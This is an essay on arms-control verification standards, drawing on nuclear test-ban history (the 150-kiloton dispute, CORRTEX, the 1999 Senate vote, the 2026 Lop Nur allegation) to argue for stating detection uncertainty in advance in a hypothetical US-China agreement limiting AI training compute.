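The Office of Technology Assessment tried to find a middle course by asking what monitors could detect despite any "credible" attempt at evasion. It concluded that seismic networks could confidently identify explosions below one kiloton if no one tried to hide them. Allowing for evasion raised the limit for high-confidence monitoring by an amount that depended on which attempts were credible, and the camps disagreed about which ones were.

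Exaggeration was common in the wider debate too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Verification* (1985) complained of enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read license plates from 200 km up, and of "professional fear-mongers" who invented bizarre ways to cheat.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Any explosion that large is easy to detect, but it was hard to measure one accurately enough to tell whether it was over the limit.

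In *The Politics of Verification*, Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount how the two governments arrived at 150 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defense secretary would accept nothing below 150, and raised the offer. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development.

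Both authors had a stake in the later argument. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, using a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction,

where *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants derived from past tests. The United States had derived its constants mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The waves from Soviet test sites lost less energy on the way, so without a correction the formula made Soviet tests look too big.

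American scientists had known about this error since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device under an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With the same error, a legal 150-kiloton test would have appeared to exceed 560 kilotons.

In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration began correcting its estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented the change as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, since tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons now looked much smaller. It also argued that experts could very accurately compare explosions at the same site, and that the pattern at one site in Kazakhstan strongly suggested violations.

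The Alaskan test had shown the need for a correction long before the treaty existed, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of one that suited the government making it. Comparing explosions at the same site can show that one was twice as large as another, but it cannot show whether the larger was 300 kilotons or 150 unless the yield of at least one is known.

Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, as would be expected if a country tested near the limit without exceeding it. If a country set off 20 explosions of exactly 150 kilotons and the errors were as likely to be high as low, about ten would appear to be over the limit. Van der Vink and Paine report that all the Soviet tests were within the 90% confidence level expected for yields of 150 kilotons or less. The US government nevertheless described some as "likely" violations.

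It was also unclear how much a small excess would matter. The treaty arrangements allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly. Both countries had been free to test much larger weapons until the limit took effect in 1976, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had used that time as the United States had.

Ratifying the treaty would have reduced the uncertainty. The two countries were supposed to exchange technical data after ratification, including the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area. Because the United States did not ratify, the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Senators who doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests were therefore delaying some of the data that would have improved the measurements.

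### What the new measurement settled

President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a more direct method before ratification. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, describes its choice, CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method requires the testing country to let foreign experts work near its weapons.

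In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a former American negotiator called these joint tests "try before buy" and believed they were why the Senate unanimously approved the treaty on September 25, 1990. By then, in the 14 years since the limit took effect, the United States had conducted about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

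The demand for CORRTEX does fairly well on two of the three questions, since the Soviet Union was able to meet it and it applied to both countries. The evidence for it was weaker, because the apparent violations came largely from an error that scientists already understood. But asking for a better measurement was reasonable, and senators who did so kept their promises when they got it.

This supports Coe and Vaynman, since closer access did satisfy the hawks. Later events fit Gallagher better. When President George H. W. Bush's administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said it would consider further limits on testing only after an undefined period of implementation. Reagan's administration had already announced that a comprehensive ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Better instruments could persuade people who objected to the instruments,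 but not an administration that wanted to keep testing.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s, American officials said that verification should be "adequate". Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Senate in 1979 that this meant detecting any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. Reagan's officials preferred "effective" and presented it as a stricter standard.

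On paper the two standards are hard to tell apart, because Nitze's definition of "effective" also rested on significant violations and a timely response. In practice, officials wanted more evidence before they would say a treaty met the new standard. Nixon's government had relied on distant seismic stations to verify the 150-kiloton limit. By the 1980s, critics said the same method was not accurate enough for "effective" verification, even though seismology had improved. Changing the adjective let the government ask for more evidence without saying what chance of missing a violation it would accept.

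Verification standards can also fall. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Assistant Secretary of State Paula DeSutter said in 2007 that the United States no longer needed the detailed lists of weapons and verification measures in START, the 1991 treaty with Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, because the Cold War was over. Her government expected less harm from Russian cheating, so it could accept more doubt about whether Russia was cheating.

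### The Senate vote of 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Diplomats call this the zero-yield standard. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

An article from the Federation of American Scientists argues that worries about verification, and about whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests, had long been proxies for a larger dispute over what keeps the country safe. It says that several wrong or inflated claims about monitoring went unchallenged in the short debate. Another article from the Federation (2000) notes that only one witness, the deputy director of the CIA, testified specifically about verification, in a closed session. The physicist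 Sidney Drell told the senators that the treaty could be "effectively verified", but that term did little to settle the dispute.

The federation favored the treaty, but in its account it also faults the treaty's supporters. Most began campaigning only a few days before the hearings, when many supposedly undecided senators had already made up their minds.

Senators could vote against the treaty without having raised their standard for verification. Many opponents had never accepted any standard for verifying a comprehensive ban, and a senator who thought the United States needed to test its weapons had a reason to vote no even if monitoring were perfect.

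### A small signal from Lop Nur

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of using decoupling to hide such tests. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A US official then said that the explosion took place at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of about 2.75. On February 17 the CTBTO said that its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so the organization could not tell from these data alone what had caused them. The CTBTO's two statements are compatible, since a network can record a tremor that is too weak to classify.

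Outside experts could not settle the matter either. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal with some features of an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), a seismologist estimates that a nuclear test of that magnitude would yield perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if it were set off in a large cavity. Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the network's analysts missed, or no test at all.

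An inspection soon afterward might have found radioactive traces or a fresh cavity. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and nine countries, including the United States and China, must still ratify it before that happens. The Polish research institute PISM (2026) thinks that the lack of inspections and the years that have passed make it hard to resolve the dispute objectively in favor of either government.

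By September, US officials were describing a 10-ton explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in October the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the monitoring system cannot verify a zero-yield standard. He is right about very small explosions, and the monitoring organization's own 500-tonne figure supports him.

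It is unclear whether Washington is changing the standard of proof it demands. It has new evidence to offer, though the public part is a weak signal and the rest is secret. It is harder to tell whether it would accept any attainable standard. In May the United States joined France and Britain in proposing talks on better test monitoring. In September it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Those steps are consistent with wanting to be able to verify a ban. But the United States also calls the treaty unverifiable while declining to ratify it and so bring its inspections into force, which suggests the opposite.

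It is also unclear whether the United States would hold itself to the same standard. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reports that Yeaw said the country was ready to carry out low-yield tests. If both countries tested, the dispute would no longer be about how to verify a ban.

### Where the skeptics have a point

Some of the skeptics' technical doubts were sound. Decoupling works, and in 1963 seismologists could not identify every underground test. Governments have also broken arms control agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Germany and Japan cheated on their commitments between the world wars, and Iraq and the hidden SS-23 missiles are later examples.

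Administrations of both parties have made the charges against Russia, which makes a purely partisan motive less likely. *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) quotes the State Department's conclusion that Russia has carried out nuclear tests with a self-sustaining chain reaction since renewing its moratorium in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* shows that the first compliance report published under President Joe Biden repeated the accusation that Russia was not observing the zero-yield standard. However, the evidence is not public, and outside experts still contest the finding.

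Skeptics also accuse governments of ignoring violations to save a treaty. In the foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), the strategist Keith Payne writes that the U.S. government is usually reluctant to call out cheating and respond to it, because it puts the arms control process first. A president who has presented a treaty as a triumph does have an incentive to overlook violations, since acknowledging one means admitting a failure, and there is nearly always some ambiguity to justify waiting for more proof.

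A treaty's defenders can therefore also keep raising the standard of proof, by demanding ever stronger evidence of a violation. The same questions apply to them. If no photograph, document or witness that monitors could realistically obtain would persuade them that a rival had cheated, they are as unreasonable as the critic who demands absolute assurance.

Christopher Ford, a former State Department verification official, makes the conservative case for a high standard in *Wellen and Ford*, a published debate. He argues that if the other side had good intentions, its weapons would be less worrying and arms control would matter less. In his view, a treaty is needed with a state that cannot be entirely trusted, and since the United States will comply, it must be "bloody sure" that the other side will too. This is a good argument for demanding strong monitoring of a rival, but it doesn't establish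 how much certainty is enough, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

### Two objections to a compute threshold

Suppose the United States and China adopt Daley's warning agreement, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. They agree that monitors should have at least an 80% chance of discovering a covert run on 5,000 H100s in time to respond. Such a run takes 19 months. If a response takes three months, monitors have 16 months to detect the run. With a 10% chance of detection each month, they have about an 82% chance of discovering it in time, which meets the standard.

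A year later, researchers publish training methods that need only a third of the computation. With the same 5,000 chips, a cheat could now train an equally capable model in a little over six months, and the chance of finding the project in time would fall to about 30%. A senator refuses to renew the agreement unless the two governments lower the threshold and improve monitoring. This is a fair revision because the evidence is new and anyone can check it. The demand is also specific, since monitors could restore the chance to 80% by finding 38% of such projects each month, or 26% if the governments cut their response time to one month. The stricter rules would also bind American laboratories.

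Another senator objects that China could be running 100 H100s in the basement of an office building, where no satellite would find them. The senator will not support renewing the agreement until China proves it has no undeclared chips anywhere, but rejects any Chinese search of American basements.

Both governments knew when they signed that monitors would miss a site with only 100 H100s. They accepted this because such a site would need about 79 years to reach the threshold. No inspection could provide the proof the senator wants, and the senator would not let China look for the same proof in the United States. Daley expects some demands like this to be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements.

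A basement with 100 H100s would be a fair objection if the cap were 10^24 operations, since those chips could reach it in less than ten months. It would also be a fair objection if someone showed that so few chips were now enough to train a dangerous model.

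## Whether stating the uncertainty in advance keeps the standard from shifting

The senator's objection about chips in a basement was easy to answer because both governments had set a numerical standard before signing. If they had promised only "effective verification", a hundred chips in an office building might have looked like a newly discovered flaw in the agreement.

Daley hopes that explicit numbers would help in the same way in real disputes. His argument comes down to four claims:

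1. If governments never say how much doubt an agreement leaves, its opponents can make that doubt sound as large as they like.
2. A published detection limit, probability and deadline fix what the monitors promised to do.
3. Someone who later demands more must therefore show that the monitors are breaking the promise, show that the promise no longer protects anyone, or admit to wanting a stricter one.
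4. Politicians find it costly to admit that.

Most of this is nearly true by definition. The exception is the claim that politicians would be reluctant to tighten the standard, which is a guess about their behavior. A senator whose voters dislike the agreement might be proud to announce a stricter standard. Daley expects his proposals to slow the cycle of doubt and new demands, but not to stop it.

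### How Daley would test the doubt

Daley wants experts to attack the monitoring before politicians do. He calls this "red-teaming doubt," after the practice of having a "red team" play the attacker to find weaknesses.

The two governments would start by agreeing on threat models, which describe the cheater that monitors have to catch, including its resources and how it might hide. In the test-ban debates, each camp chose its own assumptions. An agreed threat model for AI might include a data center inside an aluminum smelter, where the smelter's power use would mask that of the chips, but leave out one under a mountain. Anyone who later wanted to add the mountain scenario would have to explain what had made it more plausible.

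Testers would disclose who paid them, since companies that sell sensors and chip makers that want to avoid inspections both have an interest in the result. An independent team would repeat the tests. The results would include confidence intervals, ranges that show how far the true figure might be from the measured one.

Those ranges would be wide at first. If analysts found 27 of 30 hidden test sites, the measured rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 73% to 98%. To show with 95% confidence that they can find at least 90% of sites, they would need to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. Supporting a promise of 90% would therefore take dozens of tests, each with a real or simulated site unknown to the analysts.

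Some of this work could be public. For the rest, Daley proposes a panel whose members have security clearances or the trust of both governments. It would publish its conclusions and the ranges around them, but not its methods. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence did something similar when it reviewed the 1990 rules for verifying the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. It wrote more than 100 classified pages on subjects including evasion, monitoring and counterintelligence, and released only the key findings. But the committee was advising one legislature, while Daley's panel would have to satisfy two rival governments.

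Daley also wants any demand for new access to rest on tested evidence. The Nevada tunnel explosion this September was one such test. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the aim was to improve detection of the kind of testing China is alleged to be hiding. Measurements from a real tunnel are a better basis for a demand than assumptions about one, but a US agency ran the experiment, and China has little reason to accept the findings unless it can check them.

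### A clause with numbers in it

An AI agreement might state its residual uncertainty like this:

> The agreed monitoring will have at least a 90% chance of finding any undeclared data center that draws more than 10 megawatts within 60 days of the site reaching that power. The parties make no claim about smaller sites. They will review these figures every six months, using the results of joint tests.

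The wording is only an illustration. The 10-megawatt figure comes from public research on what satellites can find when nobody is hiding the site. Concealed sites are harder to find, so the parties could promise 90% detection only after testing all their monitoring, including power records and informants, against the agreed threat models. The promise is also ambitious, because finding 90% of sites within 60 days requires about a 68% chance of detection each month, compared with 10% in most of the earlier examples.

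The table shows how long sites of different sizes would need for a run of 10^26 operations, and how much time the other side would have left if monitors found the site on day 60.

| Undeclared site | H100-equivalents | Length of the run | Time left after day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 3,000 | 965 days | No deadline applies |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 289 days | 229 days |
| 20 MW | 20,000 | 145 days | 85 days |
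| 100 MW | 100,000 | 29 days | None |

The largest site would finish its run a month before the deadline, so the parties would have the least protection against the sites that matter most. Sites that large take a long time to build and are hard to miss, so the drafters could start the 60-day period for them when construction begins.

### Three disputes under the clause

A newspaper reports a rumor that one country is running a secret 3-megawatt data center, and the other country demands the right to search any building that uses that much power. Even if the rumor is true, it does not show that the monitoring has failed, because nobody promised to find a site that small. The site would also need more than two and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The second country is therefore asking for a stricter standard, and it should say so and explain what was wrong with the old one.

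That government can still ask questions. In Daley's agreement, the secretariat can already request managed access when evidence suggests a breach. The nuclear test-ban treaty also provides for consultation and clarification, which Chalmers and Wingo (2024) cover in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A rumor may be a good reason to use rights the parties have already granted, but it does not justify new ones.

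New access would be easier to justify if investigators found that seven 3-megawatt sites shared a fast network, because together they would have as much computing power as one 21-megawatt site. The clause does not cover linked sites, so a better draft would set a limit for them too.

The tremors near Lop Nur in 2020 led to a similar dispute. The CTBTO could point to its published limit of 500 tonnes and decline to say what had caused them. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, reports that NORSAR put their size at only 3 to 15 tonnes. If a hidden test had been decoupled in hard rock, its actual size might have been 60 to 600 tonnes. The published limit didn't settle what China had done, but it let outsiders see that the network was working as described and that its failure to identify a test of this size was little evidence of whether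 one had taken place.

The second dispute starts when a whistleblower reveals a 20-megawatt site that has been running for 200 days. The country that hid it has broken the agreement and should face the agreed penalties, but the parties also have to decide whether the monitoring needs to change. With a 90% chance of detection, monitors will miss one site in ten, so failing to find a site until day 70 could be bad luck. But if the chance of finding the site had been the same every day, the monitors would have missed it for 200 days only about once in 2,000 times, so it is far more likely that they had a blind spot.

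Discovering a hidden site justifies new access once investigators know how the site escaped detection. If it drew its electricity through a declared steel mill, monitors have a good case for reading the meters at that mill and similar plants. Reading source code at declared laboratories would not have helped them find the site, so the discovery does not justify that access.

In the third dispute, researchers publish a training method that halves the computation needed to train a given model. Monitors can find sites as well as before, but a 10-megawatt site can now train the same model in 145 days instead of 289. If monitors find the site on day 60, the other government has 85 days left, slightly less than the three months it needs to respond in the earlier examples.

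The evidence is new, and either side can check it by trying the method, so it justifies an immediate review. Whether it justifies new access depends on how the governments respond. They could prepare a faster response, which would require no access. Or they could restore the original margin by lowering the limit to 5 megawatts. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellite monitoring might fail below 10 megawatts, so monitors would probably need power records or more inspections.

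The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it took effect, and few governments would have to agree, which makes changes quicker. Speed matters because, if efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for the same result halves about every seven and a half months. A review every six months could keep up with that rate, but not with a sixteenfold yearly gain, which would halve the computation needed every three months.

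### Objections to publishing the numbers

If monitors publish a detection limit of 10 megawatts, a state that wants to cheat can build a 9-megawatt site. But a state that can hide a data center can probably work out roughly what satellites can detect, and researchers have already published the figure. Monitors may also be able to detect activity below the published limit. The CTBTO's 500-tonne detection limit applies worldwide, but Liang cites two experts who think that records of past explosions at a known test site could let the network detect new ones there of a few tons or less. A state that trusted the published limit and set off a 400-tonne explosion at an old test site might well be caught.

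Opponents can also quote the number against the agreement. They could say in a speech that the government admits it will miss one secret data center in ten. Something similar happened with the 150-kiloton limit. With an uncertainty factor of two, a test measured at 150 kilotons had an actual yield between 75 and 300 kilotons, with 95% confidence. Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties and then called them a fatal flaw in seismic verification.

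More reassuringly, the same factor of two also means that a real 300-kiloton test would have had only about a 2.5% chance of measuring 150 or less. If the government had kept the uncertainty secret, opponents could still have called seismology inaccurate, and supporters would have had no figures to answer with. Even with good figures, the argument went on for most of the 1980s.

The probability of a rare, deliberate act is also hard to estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has such a record for secret AI data centers, and a cheat will avoid the hiding places that testers have tried. The clause avoids part of this problem because it covers only the chance of finding a site that exists, so the parties do not have to agree on how likely the other is to build one.

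Testers can measure how often monitors detect each known method of hiding a site. The panel has to use judgment to estimate the chance that a cheater will invent a better method, and it should publish that estimate separately. If monitors find 95% of sites hidden by known methods, and panel members put the chance of a new method that defeats them completely at 10% to 30%, the overall chance of detection is between about 67% and 86%. The panel could not honestly support a promise of 90%.

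Daley concedes that a panel cannot create shared assurance if the parties distrust it, and secrecy makes trust harder. In the 150-kiloton dispute, the US government classified the constants it used to convert seismic readings into yields, so outsiders could not check the calculations behind its accusations against the Soviet Union. If a panel publishes its conclusions without its methods, readers will not be able to check those conclusions either.

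Including likely critics in stating the uncertainty would help keep the standard from shifting. The 19-member advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study of seismic monitoring included a former head of the CIA, staff from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and academic seismologists. That made it hard to dismiss the study as the work of one camp, but the members came from American institutions. The United States and China might need two national panels that set test problems for each other and publish both uncertainty ranges when they disagree.

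Stating the uncertainty in advance does not prevent a government from withdrawing. A president who wants to train AI without limits can cite the national interest without claiming that the monitors failed. Published numbers are more useful when a government that wants to leave blames verification to look reasonable, because its allies and undecided legislators can compare the complaint with what the government signed.

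### Twenty years of tests before a treaty

Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which met from 1976 to 1996, as evidence that rivals can do technical work together before they agree on a treaty. Sweden had proposed the group to make some progress while governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a nuclear test ban, according to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017). The members, mostly seismologists, reported to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Their task was to design a monitoring system, and they had no mandate to negotiate.

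Dahlman (2013), one of the group's chairmen, describes how the group worked in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear*. By 1978 the group had a basic design, with more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centers to process the results. It then tried out the design in many small tests and three large ones.

In the first large test, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported data to centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Most of the events they analyzed were earthquakes, so Soviet and American scientists could work together without needing a nuclear explosion to study. The second test, in 1991, added a center in Canberra and direct links between the centers' computers. Afterward the group changed the design to about 50 stations reporting continuously, about 100 more supplying data on request, and a single center.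 Sixty countries took part in the third test, which began in 1995 and continued while the treaty's own network was starting up.

This is good evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement. VERTIC credits the group with helping to sustain the idea of a ban when there was little or no political support for one. The same history is weaker evidence that a shared technical baseline leads to a treaty or protects one. By the time governments negotiated the ban, the Cold War had ended and Moscow had stopped testing, which may explain their agreement better than the seismology does.

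The Senate's 1999 vote counts against Daley's argument. The group's experimental center in Washington was still open when senators rejected a treaty whose seismic monitoring had been tested on a large scale for 15 years. But many of them opposed a complete ban no matter how well it could be verified. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether shared testing can persuade open-minded people, though it suggests there may be too few of them.

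An AI version of the group would have to work much faster than the original, which held its first large test eight years after it was founded. If training methods improved threefold a year for eight years, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.5 × 10^22. Daley proposes short, revisable cycles of testing, which might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies, government agencies and independent scientists would test what each monitoring method can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

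Unofficial exercises could start soon, but they would lack a formal link like the one the group had to the Geneva conference. Dahlman considers that link important because it made it easier for governments to send experts and pay for stations and tests. Shih and colleagues, writing in November, discuss how China and the United States could develop verification methods that both trust. They offer considerations for that research rather than results, and think that practical arrangements will need to involve public authorities and industry.

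### A stated tolerance that did not hold

There is little direct evidence that stating a standard in advance restrains later demands, and the closest case is discouraging. The Soviet Union first suggested the allowance for one or two slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the text the two governments agreed on, under which such a breach would not be a violation but would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

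The US government told Moscow that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. It sent the whole understanding to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976. The understanding did not prevent the American accusations of the 1980s or the demand for a new method of measurement.

The wording left room for the accusations because it did not specify how large a "slight" breach could be or how far a reading had to exceed 150 kilotons to count as a breach. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, the two sides might have agreed that no single reading below 300 kilotons would count. They would also have needed to agree on the correction for Soviet geology. Officials who wanted to accuse the other side would then have had to produce a higher reading or argue openly for a different rule. The case shows that a vague tolerance can fail, but it does not show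 that a precise one would have kept the standard from shifting.

The Senate's approval of the treaty in 1990 is more encouraging, but it came after the new method had reduced senators' doubt, so it did not test whether they would keep to a level of doubt they had already accepted.

This year, the CTBTO's published limit clarified the dispute over the 2020 tremors but did not stop American officials from calling the treaty unverifiable.

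Stating the uncertainty in advance is partly like registering a clinical trial. Researchers register the main outcome before the trial starts so that they cannot quietly replace it with whichever result looks best. Some still switch outcomes, but anyone who reads the registration can catch them, and a journal can refuse to publish the paper. Nobody has that power over a legislature, so published limits would restrain senators who wanted to change the standard for an AI agreement only if voters, allies or colleagues noticed the change and objected.
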